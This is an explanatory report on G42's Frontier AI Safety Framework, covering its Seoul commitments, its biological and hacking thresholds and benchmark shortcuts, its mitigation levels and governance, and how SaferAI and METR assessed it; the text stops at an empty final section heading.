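# G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework and the Seoul commitments

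## What did G42 promise in Seoul, and how was its framework written?

G42 is a technology holding group from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, with businesses in artificial intelligence, cloud computing, data centres and health care. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, G42 and fifteen other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge often called the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to work out how they would detect and limit severe risks from their most capable AI models, and to publish this as a safety framework. G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025.

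### The company that signed

At the time of the summit, G42's chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, and its chief executive was Peng Xiao. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, both held stakes. Microsoft had bought a stake in April 2024, a month before the summit. Stickings, in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*, reported that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and described a partnership to increase the number of AI developers in the Middle East. The deal placed conditions on G42's use of American technology.

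G42 was a modest developer of AI models. Its best-known system was Jais, a language model for Arabic and English. G42's subsidiary Inception released it in August 2023 with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip maker Cerebras. The first version had 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and a version with 30 billion followed that November. Falcon 180B, built in Abu Dhabi by the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute, had six times as many parameters as the larger Jais.

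The signatories limited the pledge to "frontier" AI, which they defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. G42's Jais fell far short of that standard. Taken literally, then, the pledge G42 signed in May 2024 did not restrict any model it had already built, only those it might build later.

### What the signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Most of the substance is in the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. The second is accountability, which means that companies assign people, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the other commitments. The third is transparency to outsiders, including governments.

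The first outcome centres on a procedure with thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that it would be intolerable for one of its models to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Under the commitments, it must write down that threshold, explain how it chose it and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It must then test its models, including before release, and monitor how close they come to the threshold. It must also describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security around its weights, the file of learned numbers that someone stealing the model would want. The company may continue if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

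That last clause drew most of the attention in 2024, and it is strong because it covers building a model as well as releasing it. But the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A signatory that sets a very high threshold may never have to stop building or releasing a model. The commitments limit this discretion a little. Thresholds should be set with input from "trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one.

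The reference to home governments fits G42 poorly. Signatories may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details with trusted actors, and the text again names the home government. G42's home government is the UAE, whose national security adviser was the company's chairman, so its officials are not independent of the firm in the way the drafters seem to have assumed.

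Signatories also affirmed a list of current good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weak points), investing in security against outside thieves and insiders, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Companies may change their approach afterwards if they say so publicly and give their reasons.

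The commitments are explicitly voluntary. They create no body to check compliance and no penalty for a company that ignores them. In the UK government's press release announcing the pledge on 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called it an important step but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That is probably the best case for a pledge without enforcement, since outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its written commitments. G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, spoke in the same release of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance".

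### Who signed and who published

Sixteen organisations signed the commitments at first. The UK government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, the day after G42 published its framework. MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

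Two organisations, METR and SaferAI, have tracked the promise to publish frameworks, and both count twelve published. METR is an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and it keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. SaferAI is a governance and research nonprofit that rates how AI developers manage risk, according to a project page on the funding platform Manifund. Its count comes from its study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The table follows METR's list as of December 2025.

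| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic\*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia\*, OpenAI, xAI |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI\*, Inflection AI, MiniMax\*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Related document only (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |

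\* Joined after the Seoul summit.

Nine of the eleven signatories headquartered in the United States published a framework, but only three of the nine headquartered elsewhere did: Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, and G42. METR cautions that including a document on its list does not mean it endorses the contents.

The closest comparison is the Technology Innovation Institute, which is based in the same city as G42 and signed on the same day. Its Falcon models gave it at least as good a claim as G42 to be working near the frontier. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told the UK government in 2024 that the institute was committed to releasing its language models as open source. Yet METR listed it among the six signatories without a framework, and Stelling and colleagues, who revised their study in or after February 2026, name the same six. Neither source shows whether the institute has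 published anything since. The deadline had already passed many months earlier, and the commitments set no consequence for missing it.

### How G42 wrote the framework

G42 published its framework about eight and a half months after signing the commitments. The framework briefly explains how the company chose which dangers to watch for, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote in full. G42 began with its own risk analysis and identified potentially hazardous capabilities related to biological risks, cybersecurity, and "autonomous operations in specialized fields". It then refined the list with METR and SaferAI, ranking capabilities by their potential impact and by "how feasibly they can be measured and monitored".

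G42 chose two capabilities to monitor from the start: offensive hacking and help with biological weapons. It moved autonomous operation to a list of possible later additions, which also includes the large-scale manipulation of people's behaviour. Autonomous operation here means AI systems making critical decisions unsupervised in fields such as health care or defence.

Selecting by measurability is reasonable because the Seoul commitments call for thresholds that someone can check, and a limit that nobody knows how to test for would be close to worthless. But the dangers that are hardest to measure may also be serious, and under this rule they are not monitored until the science improves. According to the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), half of the twelve published frameworks cover AI that automates AI research or improves itself. That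 capability is not among G42's two or the two it may add. Stelling and colleagues credit G42 with naming the outsiders who influenced its choices, but object that it never says what level of impact or measurability was enough, or why it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

G42's public statements have obscured this narrowing. When G42 (2025) announced the framework, it listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among the risks for which the document sets clear thresholds. It repeated the claim eight months later in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The framework sets no threshold for these risks. The claim may just be left over from an earlier draft, but anyone who relied on the announcement would think the framework broader than it is.

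It is harder to tell how much of the text came from METR and SaferAI, because G42 has described their part in different ways. According to the framework, the two groups helped refine a list of risks when G42 was choosing which to cover. In its announcement, G42 also said that their insights "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies." By October 2025, G42 was saying that its teams had "worked intensively" with both groups to develop the whole framework.

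SaferAI has confirmed its involvement, but only briefly. In a footnote to their study, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing" G42's framework. They include the disclosure because the study also scores the framework, but they do not explain which passages SaferAI worked on or what advice G42 turned down.

METR appears to have published no account of its own. It does offer help to any developer considering such a policy, and it has published a template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, a description that fitted G42 well. Both the template and G42's framework start with benchmark tests and go on to deeper evaluations only if those raise concern. Both name the benchmarks LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench and eyeballvul for hacking, and both single out AI tools for biological design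 as needing extra attention. These similarities don't prove that G42 worked from the template, since Microsoft's framework has a similar two-stage design and the benchmarks are public. The template also lists automated AI research among its three main hazards, which G42's framework does not.

It is also unclear whether G42 paid METR and SaferAI for their help. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models for its research. The statement does not mention G42, but if it has no exceptions, G42 did not pay METR. There seems to be no public statement about whether G42 paid SaferAI. A fee would not by itself discredit the advice, since companies often pay outside experts. It would matter more for SaferAI than for METR, because SaferAI later graded the framework.

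There is also little sign that G42 consulted anyone beyond these two groups. The Seoul text suggests input from home governments where appropriate, but Stelling and colleagues found no evidence in the framework that G42 had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on how much risk to accept.

G42 released the finished document on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened, and presented it there. G42 therefore met the deadline for the only Seoul promise that had one.

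## What does the framework require G42 to do?

Under the framework, G42 tests its AI models for two dangerous capabilities: help with biological weapons, and offensive hacking. Before a model gains either one, G42 must have stronger protections in place. If it can't, it must restrict the model's release or pause its development, depending on which protection is missing. G42 first decides whether a model is weak enough to skip the serious tests, which is the most important step for a company behind the frontier.

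### The two thresholds

For each danger, G42 sets a Frontier Capability Threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs much stronger safeguards. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable a person who knows only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or help someone design a new weapon that could do far more damage. The novice is more likely to get help from a general chatbot, but a specialised model trained on DNA and protein data could help design a new weapon even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

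A model crosses the hacking threshold if it can automate powerful cyberattacks that could cause critical damage. Requiring automation makes the threshold narrower than some other companies'. METR compares G42's wording with Microsoft's, which rates a model as high-risk if it gives an attacker of low or medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. A model that made a mediocre hacker much more dangerous, but still needed the hacker to carry out the attack, would be high-risk under Microsoft's wording but might not cross G42's threshold.

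G42 attaches no numbers to either threshold and does not define "critical damage". Most companies also describe their thresholds in words, but the start-up Magic defined part of its own as a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure.

G42 expects to consider near-miss incidents, advice from outside experts and changes in industry standards when deciding whether to add thresholds for autonomous operation or manipulation.

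### How G42 tests a model

G42 starts with tests that are easy to run, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. For biology, it measures a language model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, and on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. For hacking, it uses Cybench, a collection of security puzzles, and eyeballvul, in which the model looks for known flaws in real software. G42 tests models trained on biological or chemical data differently, by comparing their predictions of complex biological interactions with new research.

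G42 need not test its model further for a given danger if the model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below the capability threshold". In that case, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. G42 does not specify who must have evaluated the outside model, so the evaluator could be the company that built it.

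If the benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous level of skill, G42 moves to in-depth tests. These include capability elicitation, which means trying to find the most a model can do. Testers may refine their prompts, give the model software tools, or train it further so that it stops refusing. For biology, they compare its answers about weapons development with those of experts. They may also have volunteers attempt realistic but safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. For hacking, they let the model attack well-defended targets in a closed environment. G42 says it may test a model built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language, but it does not promise to.

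### What happens at a threshold

The framework has two sets of increasingly strict protections. Deployment Mitigation Levels (DMLs) guard against misuse of a released model, and Security Mitigation Levels (SMLs) guard against theft of its weights or of sensitive data.

| Level | Objective | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| DML 1 | Nothing beyond basic good practice | For example, a published description of the model, a channel for users to report harm, security training for staff |
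| DML 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice, automate powerful cyberattacks, or produce fraud and misinformation | Live filters on prompts and answers, later review of stored conversations, robustness tests, release to trusted users first |
| DML 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Live detection of unusual activity, encrypted data handling, simulated attacks, red-teaming, staged release |
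| DML 4 | The model resists concerted misuse with state support | Not yet defined |
| SML 1 | Nothing beyond basic good practice | None; G42 may release the weights openly |
| SML 2 | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to get the weights | Access by job role and from approved locations only, separate networks, red-teaming by staff and outsiders, simulated attacks |
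| SML 3 | Weights and key algorithmic secrets are safe from concerted theft with state support | SML 2 measures, plus encryption, joint approval of sensitive operations, and checks on every user |
| SML 4 | Weights are safe from concerted theft with state support | Not yet defined |

G42 must achieve both DML 2 and SML 2 before a model reaches either threshold. It therefore needs to recognize when a model is approaching one, but it has not set a score at which a model counts as close.

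Only Level 2 currently has a trigger. After a model crosses a threshold, G42 must revise the framework to add a more advanced threshold, which would call for protections such as DML 3 and SML 3. G42 will define the Level 4 measures once its models need Level 3. In what looks like a drafting error, only SML 3 mentions algorithmic secrets, which makes it slightly more demanding than SML 4 as written.

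The more immediate problem is that SML 2's objective is very ambitious for the measures it requires. G42 wants to make theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored groups, but doesn't require the weights to be encrypted until SML 3. In the passages METR quotes, Microsoft encrypts the weights of its high-risk models to meet a lower objective, which is to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders.

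DML 2's objective includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as fraud and misinformation, but only biological and hacking capabilities can trigger it. A model that was dangerously good at chemical weapons and nothing else could stay at DML 1.

G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary DML, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary SML. This split makes some sense, because keeping a model from outsiders prevents them from misusing it, but thieves can steal even an unreleased model. Still, both rules are looser than G42's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy such a model at all. "Restricted" could mean a complete halt or a release to a few hundred customers. The pause applies only to the model in question, so G42 could keep developing a different, more capable one. METR's template for developers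 behind the frontier prevents this by extending the halt to other models of comparable or greater capability.

### Who oversees it

The Frontier AI Governance Board, which oversees G42's frontier models, is a committee of four managers, not the company's board of directors. When G42 announced the framework in February 2025, it named the members as Andrew Jackson, Chief Responsible AI Officer; Adele O'Herlihy, Head of Responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, Head of Technology Risk; and Martin Edelman, General Counsel. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the business behind Jais, and G42 noted this role in its press release.

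The Board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates reports that someone has broken the rules, and proposes changes to the framework. It refers serious breaches to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves the changes. The company's directors have no part in this, whereas at Naver, the South Korean signatory, the board of directors or its risk committee makes the final decisions.

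By October 2025, G42 described a "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee", which appears to be the same body with a new name and a wider remit. Frontier models now need a committee's sign-off before they go live. If the committee finds a proposed project too risky and the team cannot reduce the risk, the project stops. This is a clearer veto than anything in the framework. However, G42 also makes its Responsible AI Team, a staff unit, responsible for signing off on projects, so it is not obvious who makes the final decision.

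The Board must also write an incident response plan. The framework treats incidents mainly as breaches of its own rules. Automated systems and human reviewers should detect them, and G42 may respond by cutting off external access to a model, internal access, or both. Employees can report concerns anonymously. G42 has since described a hotline called G42 Voice, which an outside firm runs and partners and other stakeholders can also use.

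G42 says it will share non-sensitive information about incidents with the relevant government bodies, and will give the UAE government more detail about the framework than it gives the public. G42 does not specify what detail, or promise to tell the government when a model crosses a threshold. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes commits the company to notify the US government if a model needs more than the standard protections.

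### A worked example

Suppose G42 has built a new Arabic-language model and needs an outside model to compare it with. On the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory protocols, METR's template lists scores of 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and 79% for human experts. Assume that G42 accepts GPT-4o as safely below its biological threshold.

If G42's model scores 50%, it is weaker than GPT-4o, and G42 presumes that it is below the threshold. If the same happens on the hacking benchmarks, the model needs only DML 1 and SML 1, so G42 publishes a description of it, gives users a way to report problems, and trains its staff in security. G42 may also publish the weights. The framework doesn't require anyone to train the model to stop refusing, connect it to tools, or question it in Arabic.

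Now suppose the model scores 65%. It is stronger than GPT-4o, so G42 cannot use the shortcut and has to run the in-depth tests, unless other preliminary results settle the matter. If the tests show the model is below the threshold, it stays at Level 1. If they show it has crossed the threshold, G42 should already have DML 2 and SML 2 in place. The live filters will have to recognise dangerous requests in Arabic as well as English, or users can get around them by switching languages. Without adequate filters, G42 must restrict the release, and without adequate security it must stop improving the model. It cannot publish the weights, and it must write the next threshold into the framework.

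But G42 could have chosen o1-preview as the reference. The same model, with the same 65%, would then be weaker than the reference and would skip the in-depth tests. Reasonable people could disagree about whether o1-preview is "definitively" below the biological threshold, and the framework leaves that decision to G42. OpenAI rated o1-preview a medium risk because it could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats, which falls short of enabling a novice.

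### Is the presumption of safety sound?

The idea behind the shortcut is sensible, because laboratory trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, and a model that is worse than a harmless one at everything relevant is unlikely to be dangerous. METR's template allows a similar comparison, and METR's (2025) example framework, based on the European Union's code of practice for AI, has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". But the shortcut is limited, because as G42's models improve, G42 will run out of stronger models that anyone would call definitively safe.

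G42 asks too little of the comparison. A gap of a single percentage point would be enough, although small gaps on benchmarks mean little. On eyeballvul, the template lists a score of 14.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 13.1% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Sonnet was newer and generally the better programmer. Under G42's rule, a finding that Opus was safe could have exempted Sonnet from further hacking tests. Scores also depend on how testers run a benchmark. GPT-4o's 57.4% comes from taking its most common answer across 32 attempts, and a rival given only one attempt at each question would usually look weaker than it is. G42 also doesn't specify what happens when a model trails the reference on one benchmark and beats it on another.

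The biology benchmarks are also in English, so they could underestimate an Arabic model that reads English poorly but would answer the same questions better in Arabic. This may be rare, since most published biology is in English and Jais was trained on both languages, but G42 would struggle to check. Inception's *Redefining Arabic Ai Evaluation* (2025) acknowledged that a lack of standardised benchmarks had held back Arabic AI. In October 2025, G42 was still developing tests of harmful content and safety in Arabic. AraGen, an Arabic benchmark that G42 had already launched, scores answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, but does not measure whether a model could help with a weapon.

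METR's template addresses several of these problems. A developer sets score limits in advance, well below the scores of the reference models and human experts, and its model must stay under all of them. The model must also stay under a separate limit on general ability. A model with special training on chemical or biological data cannot use the easier route. G42 could adopt these conditions with little effort and still avoid expensive tests for most of its models.

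### Other companies' models and open weights

The framework's rules on testing, restriction and pausing apply to G42's own models but not to other companies' models in its data centres, which leaves out a large part of its business. Core42, a G42 company that sells cloud computing, gives customers access to the latest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's state oil company will use OpenAI's Frontier service under a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42. Testing these models falls to their developers, whose policies vary. Anthropic's policy, for instance, requires the company to document how its models stay protected in a partner's environment.

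G42 uses a checklist of more than forty questions to vet AI it brings in from outside vendors. The listed topics include legal compliance, training data, privacy and bias, but not biological weapons or hacking. It is unclear whether the checklist applies when a customer runs someone else's model on G42's machines.

The rules on open weights are stricter. G42 may publish a model's weights at SML 1, but SML 2 is meant to keep unauthorized people from getting them, so publishing them would defeat its purpose. In effect, G42 has promised never to openly release a model that crosses either threshold. Its framework lacks the exemptions found in some others. Google DeepMind's framework allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. METR's example framework waives the duty to secure weights for a model weaker than an open-weight one already available, since a thief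 would gain little from it.

If a model is presumed to fall below the thresholds, the framework lets G42 release its weights openly without first trying to elicit its full abilities. Elicitation matters most before an open release, because once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and G42 can neither filter the model's answers nor withdraw it.

G42 also has a growing interest in open release. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). If G42 builds a frontier model that crosses the hacking threshold, it will have to keep the weights private or change the framework, and its own executives can approve the change.

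## How have outside groups judged the document?

SaferAI, the nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework, appears to be the only outside group that has graded it. In the latest version of SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 24%, the third-highest score among the twelve published frameworks. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, and the median was 18%. METR, which also advised G42, has compared the same twelve documents without grading them.

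### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The researchers used 65 criteria, which they took from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. That paper adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: how a company decides which dangers to look for.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and where it sets its thresholds.
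- Risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it tests its models and those safeguards.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who checks them and who hears about them.

For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the company doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 90% means it covers the subject in comprehensive detail. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most.

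G42 scored 24% on a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, and no company reached 50% in any of the four groups. It is fairer to compare G42 with what companies have already put in writing. The researchers calculated that a framework combining the best mark any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, more than twice G42's score.

The researchers read only the frameworks, not companies' test results or research papers, so a high mark reflects how detailed a company's promises are, not whether it kept them. When SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, however, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said a score of 100% meant that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. That reading is understandable, because SaferAI's own scale describes the top marks in terms of "implementation".

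The table shows the five highest scorers. The last column, which SaferAI did not publish, is a simple average of the three groups other than governance.

| Company | Total | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 20% |
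| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 16% |

G42 scores within three points of the median on identification, analysis and treatment. Its governance score is nearly twice the median and second only to Anthropic's. Without the governance score, G42 would drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

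### Where G42 did well and badly

G42 received 90% on five criteria. It received one of these scores for its Frontier AI Governance Board, since no other company describes a dedicated risk committee of managers. On that criterion, Meta got 25% for mentioning a leadership team, and ten companies got 10% or 0%. G42 received another 90% for promising annual external audits and a third for describing in words what its security should achieve at each level. Anthropic also received 90% on the remaining two criteria, which cover staff who want to raise concerns and the sharing of information with governments and other companies.

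On security, G42 got 90% for its objectives, but only 50% for defining the measures to achieve them and 10% for evidence that those measures would be enough. The same problem appears in SML 2, whose objective is far more ambitious than its list of protections.

G42 also scored zero on 22 of the 65 criteria. Some of these gaps are not particular to G42. For example, no company states its risk tolerance as a probability combined with an amount of harm, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. An easier version of this criterion requires only a probability attached to a described scenario. No company scored above 10% on it, and G42 scored zero.

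G42 did almost as badly on numerical thresholds. It got 10% for its capability thresholds, on a criterion that gives some credit for naming a benchmark without setting a limit. It got zero for numerical safeguard targets, such as a maximum rate at which attackers can trick a model into answering a forbidden question. Few companies set such targets, but Google DeepMind got 50% for tying its security to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

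G42 scored 2% for its protections against loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. The low score is unsurprising, since G42 listed autonomous operation as a possible later addition. The median was 6%, and the highest score was OpenAI's 30%.

The zero for outside replication seems more serious. G42 does not commit to letting independent experts repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic scored 50% on this point and OpenAI 25%. G42 can skip in-depth testing of its own model based on a comparison with an outside model that G42 chooses, so having independent experts repeat the tests would be a valuable check. An annual audit of whether G42 followed its own rules would not necessarily catch a badly chosen comparison.

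G42 also got only 25% for its promise to stop when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each got 50%, although Stelling and colleagues found loopholes in all four companies' promises.

### How the governance score adds up

The governance score in the table combines six parts. The first, decision-making, is the simple average of four marks. G42 got 0% for naming a person responsible for each risk, 90% for its management committee, 75% for its rules on whether a model may go ahead, and 50% for its procedures after an incident. Its average of 54% is the highest of any company.

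| Part of governance | Weight | G42's mark | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 54% | 13.4 |
| Advice and challenge to managers | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Audit | 20% | 57.5% | 11.5 |
| Oversight by directors or another body | 20% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 47% | 4.7 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Governance score | 100% | | 38.2 |

Governance makes up a quarter of the total, so these 38 points supply nearly 10 of G42's 24.

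G42 scored zero for oversight, though its other marks were strong. Naver scored only 10% overall but got 90% for giving its directors the final say, a power G42's directors lack. If G42 adopted the same provision, its governance score would rise by nine points and its total by about two.

### Does SaferAI's part in the drafting spoil the score?

SaferAI disclosed its conflict of interest in the study and took some precautions. One researcher marked governance, another marked everything else, and two more then checked all the marks for consistency between companies. The study also gives the reasoning for each of the 780 marks, with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement, so readers can check for favouritism. But every reviewer was a co-author, and the study does not state whether anyone who had advised G42 also marked its framework.

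G42's mark for external audit looks generous. It promised annual external audits "to verify compliance with the Framework" and got 90%. It promised internal audits in similar words, but the researchers gave those 25%, objecting that checking compliance is different from checking whether the safeguards work. Anthropic got 75% for promising roughly annual outside reviews, which it openly limited to procedure. G42 earned some of its credit by also promising to seek outside experts' advice on its tests and safeguards, but the researchers note elsewhere that it will do so only "as deemed appropriate".

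SaferAI did not publish an estimate of how much one generous mark affects the total, but its weights make it possible to calculate one. If G42 deserved only 10% for external audit, its audit score would fall from 57.5% to 17.5%. Audit is a fifth of the governance score, so governance would fall from 38% to about 30%. Governance is a quarter of the total, so the total would fall from 24% to about 22%, still above Meta's 21%.

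No other mark contributes as much to G42's total, so a mistake on one criterion could not move G42 out of third place, but mistakes on several could. If the mark for the management committee also fell to 10%, G42 would be roughly level with Meta. If all five of its 90% marks fell to 10%, it would score about 19% and come fifth, just above the median. That is an extreme assumption, since G42 clearly has a management committee on paper.

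The study also reports two of G42's scores inconsistently. The governance score is 38% in the tables but 42% in the discussion, which apparently comes from an earlier round of marking. The internal audit score is 10% in one part of the text and 25% in another. Neither discrepancy would change G42's rank.

SaferAI both advised G42 and set the criteria for grading it. This is a more plausible concern than deliberate favouritism, which seems unlikely given the 22 zeros. Campos and two of his colleagues on the study, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had also worked on the paper behind the criteria, and that paper came out in the same month as G42's framework. People who believe that a good framework needs a risk committee and outside audits will presumably recommend them to a company that asks for advice. G42 credited SaferAI and METR with helping to shape its governance, the area where it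 scored best.

At least one mark is partly circular. G42 received 25% for explaining why it left some dangers out, partly because it named its outside advisers, and SaferAI was one of them. This is a useful example of the problem but has little effect on G42's total, since the whole mark is worth little more than one point.

If SaferAI is right about what a framework should contain, following its advice improved G42's document. But an evaluator who cared more about precise thresholds than about committees could reasonably have ranked G42 below Meta and Google DeepMind.

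### Is it easier to score well from behind the frontier?

In SaferAI's results, the best mark on 24 of the 65 criteria went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from the others, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish.

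That explanation fits G42 quite well. Promising to pause development is much easier for a company whose models are far below a threshold than for one whose next model may cross it. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it measures only what companies wrote down.

The ranking is also based on Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length, but the new version might score lower on some criteria. G42's distance from first place may therefore have changed without any change to its own framework.

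### METR's comparison

METR's *Common Elements* sorts extracts from the twelve frameworks by subject so readers can compare the companies' wording. METR (2025) had already included G42 in the March 2025 edition, within two months of the framework's publication.

In the December 2025 edition, METR lists nine elements that a framework may contain, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development. G42's framework has all nine. So do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but the other six companies' frameworks each lack at least one. Amazon's, for example, has no conditions for halting development.

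This result is respectable but easy to achieve, because METR records whether a subject is present, not how well a company deals with it. All twelve companies have the accountability element, including Cohere, which SaferAI gave 7% for governance. Microsoft has all nine elements but an overall score of 18%. METR counts G42's conditions for halting development as present, while SaferAI gave the same policy 25%. Both can be right, since G42 has written such a policy but left itself a lot of discretion in applying it.

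METR quotes G42 on its two capability thresholds and four security levels, mostly without comment. In one extract, G42 says the risks of AI tools for biological design have been studied less than those of language models. G42 calls it "critical" to develop new safeguards for these tools over time, but the passage gives no specific measure or date. METR also lists the dangers each company covers, and G42's list is among the shortest. Meta covers chemical weapons as well as biological weapons and hacking, and Google DeepMind adds manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend).

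In its introduction, METR points out some companies with unusual approaches. It notes that Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. It does not include G42 among these companies.

METR also has a conflict of interest because it helped draft the document, but this matters less for a list of quotations than for a set of grades.

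### Ratings that leave G42 out

The best-known independent ranking does not include G42. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), a panel of AI researchers and governance specialists gave companies letter grades, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* lists the other companies as xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI, one of the Seoul signatories that SaferAI and METR list as having no framework. The index therefore graded a company without a published framework but left out G42, which has one. The most likely reason is that the index covers developers with prominent models.

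AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, does not appear to grade G42 either. It is unclear whether the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website that follows the signatories' progress, ever graded G42's framework. SaferAI's revised study seems to be the only assessment from 2026 that scores the framework.

These gaps matter because rankings depend a good deal on what the evaluator counts. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's panel also rated Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on written commitments, whereas the other two also consider things like safety research and the documents companies publish about individual models. Nobody seems to have assessed G42 on those broader criteria.

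## Has G42 kept its promises, and what would make it do so?

G42 published its first annual transparency report in October 2025, but there is no public sign of the external audits it promised. Most of its other commitments concern internal work that outsiders cannot check. The strongest outside pressure on G42 comes from the United States, which controls the company's supply of advanced chips. However, the published conditions on those chips cover securing the hardware and keeping it from unauthorized users, not the safety of G42's models.

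### The record up to December 2026

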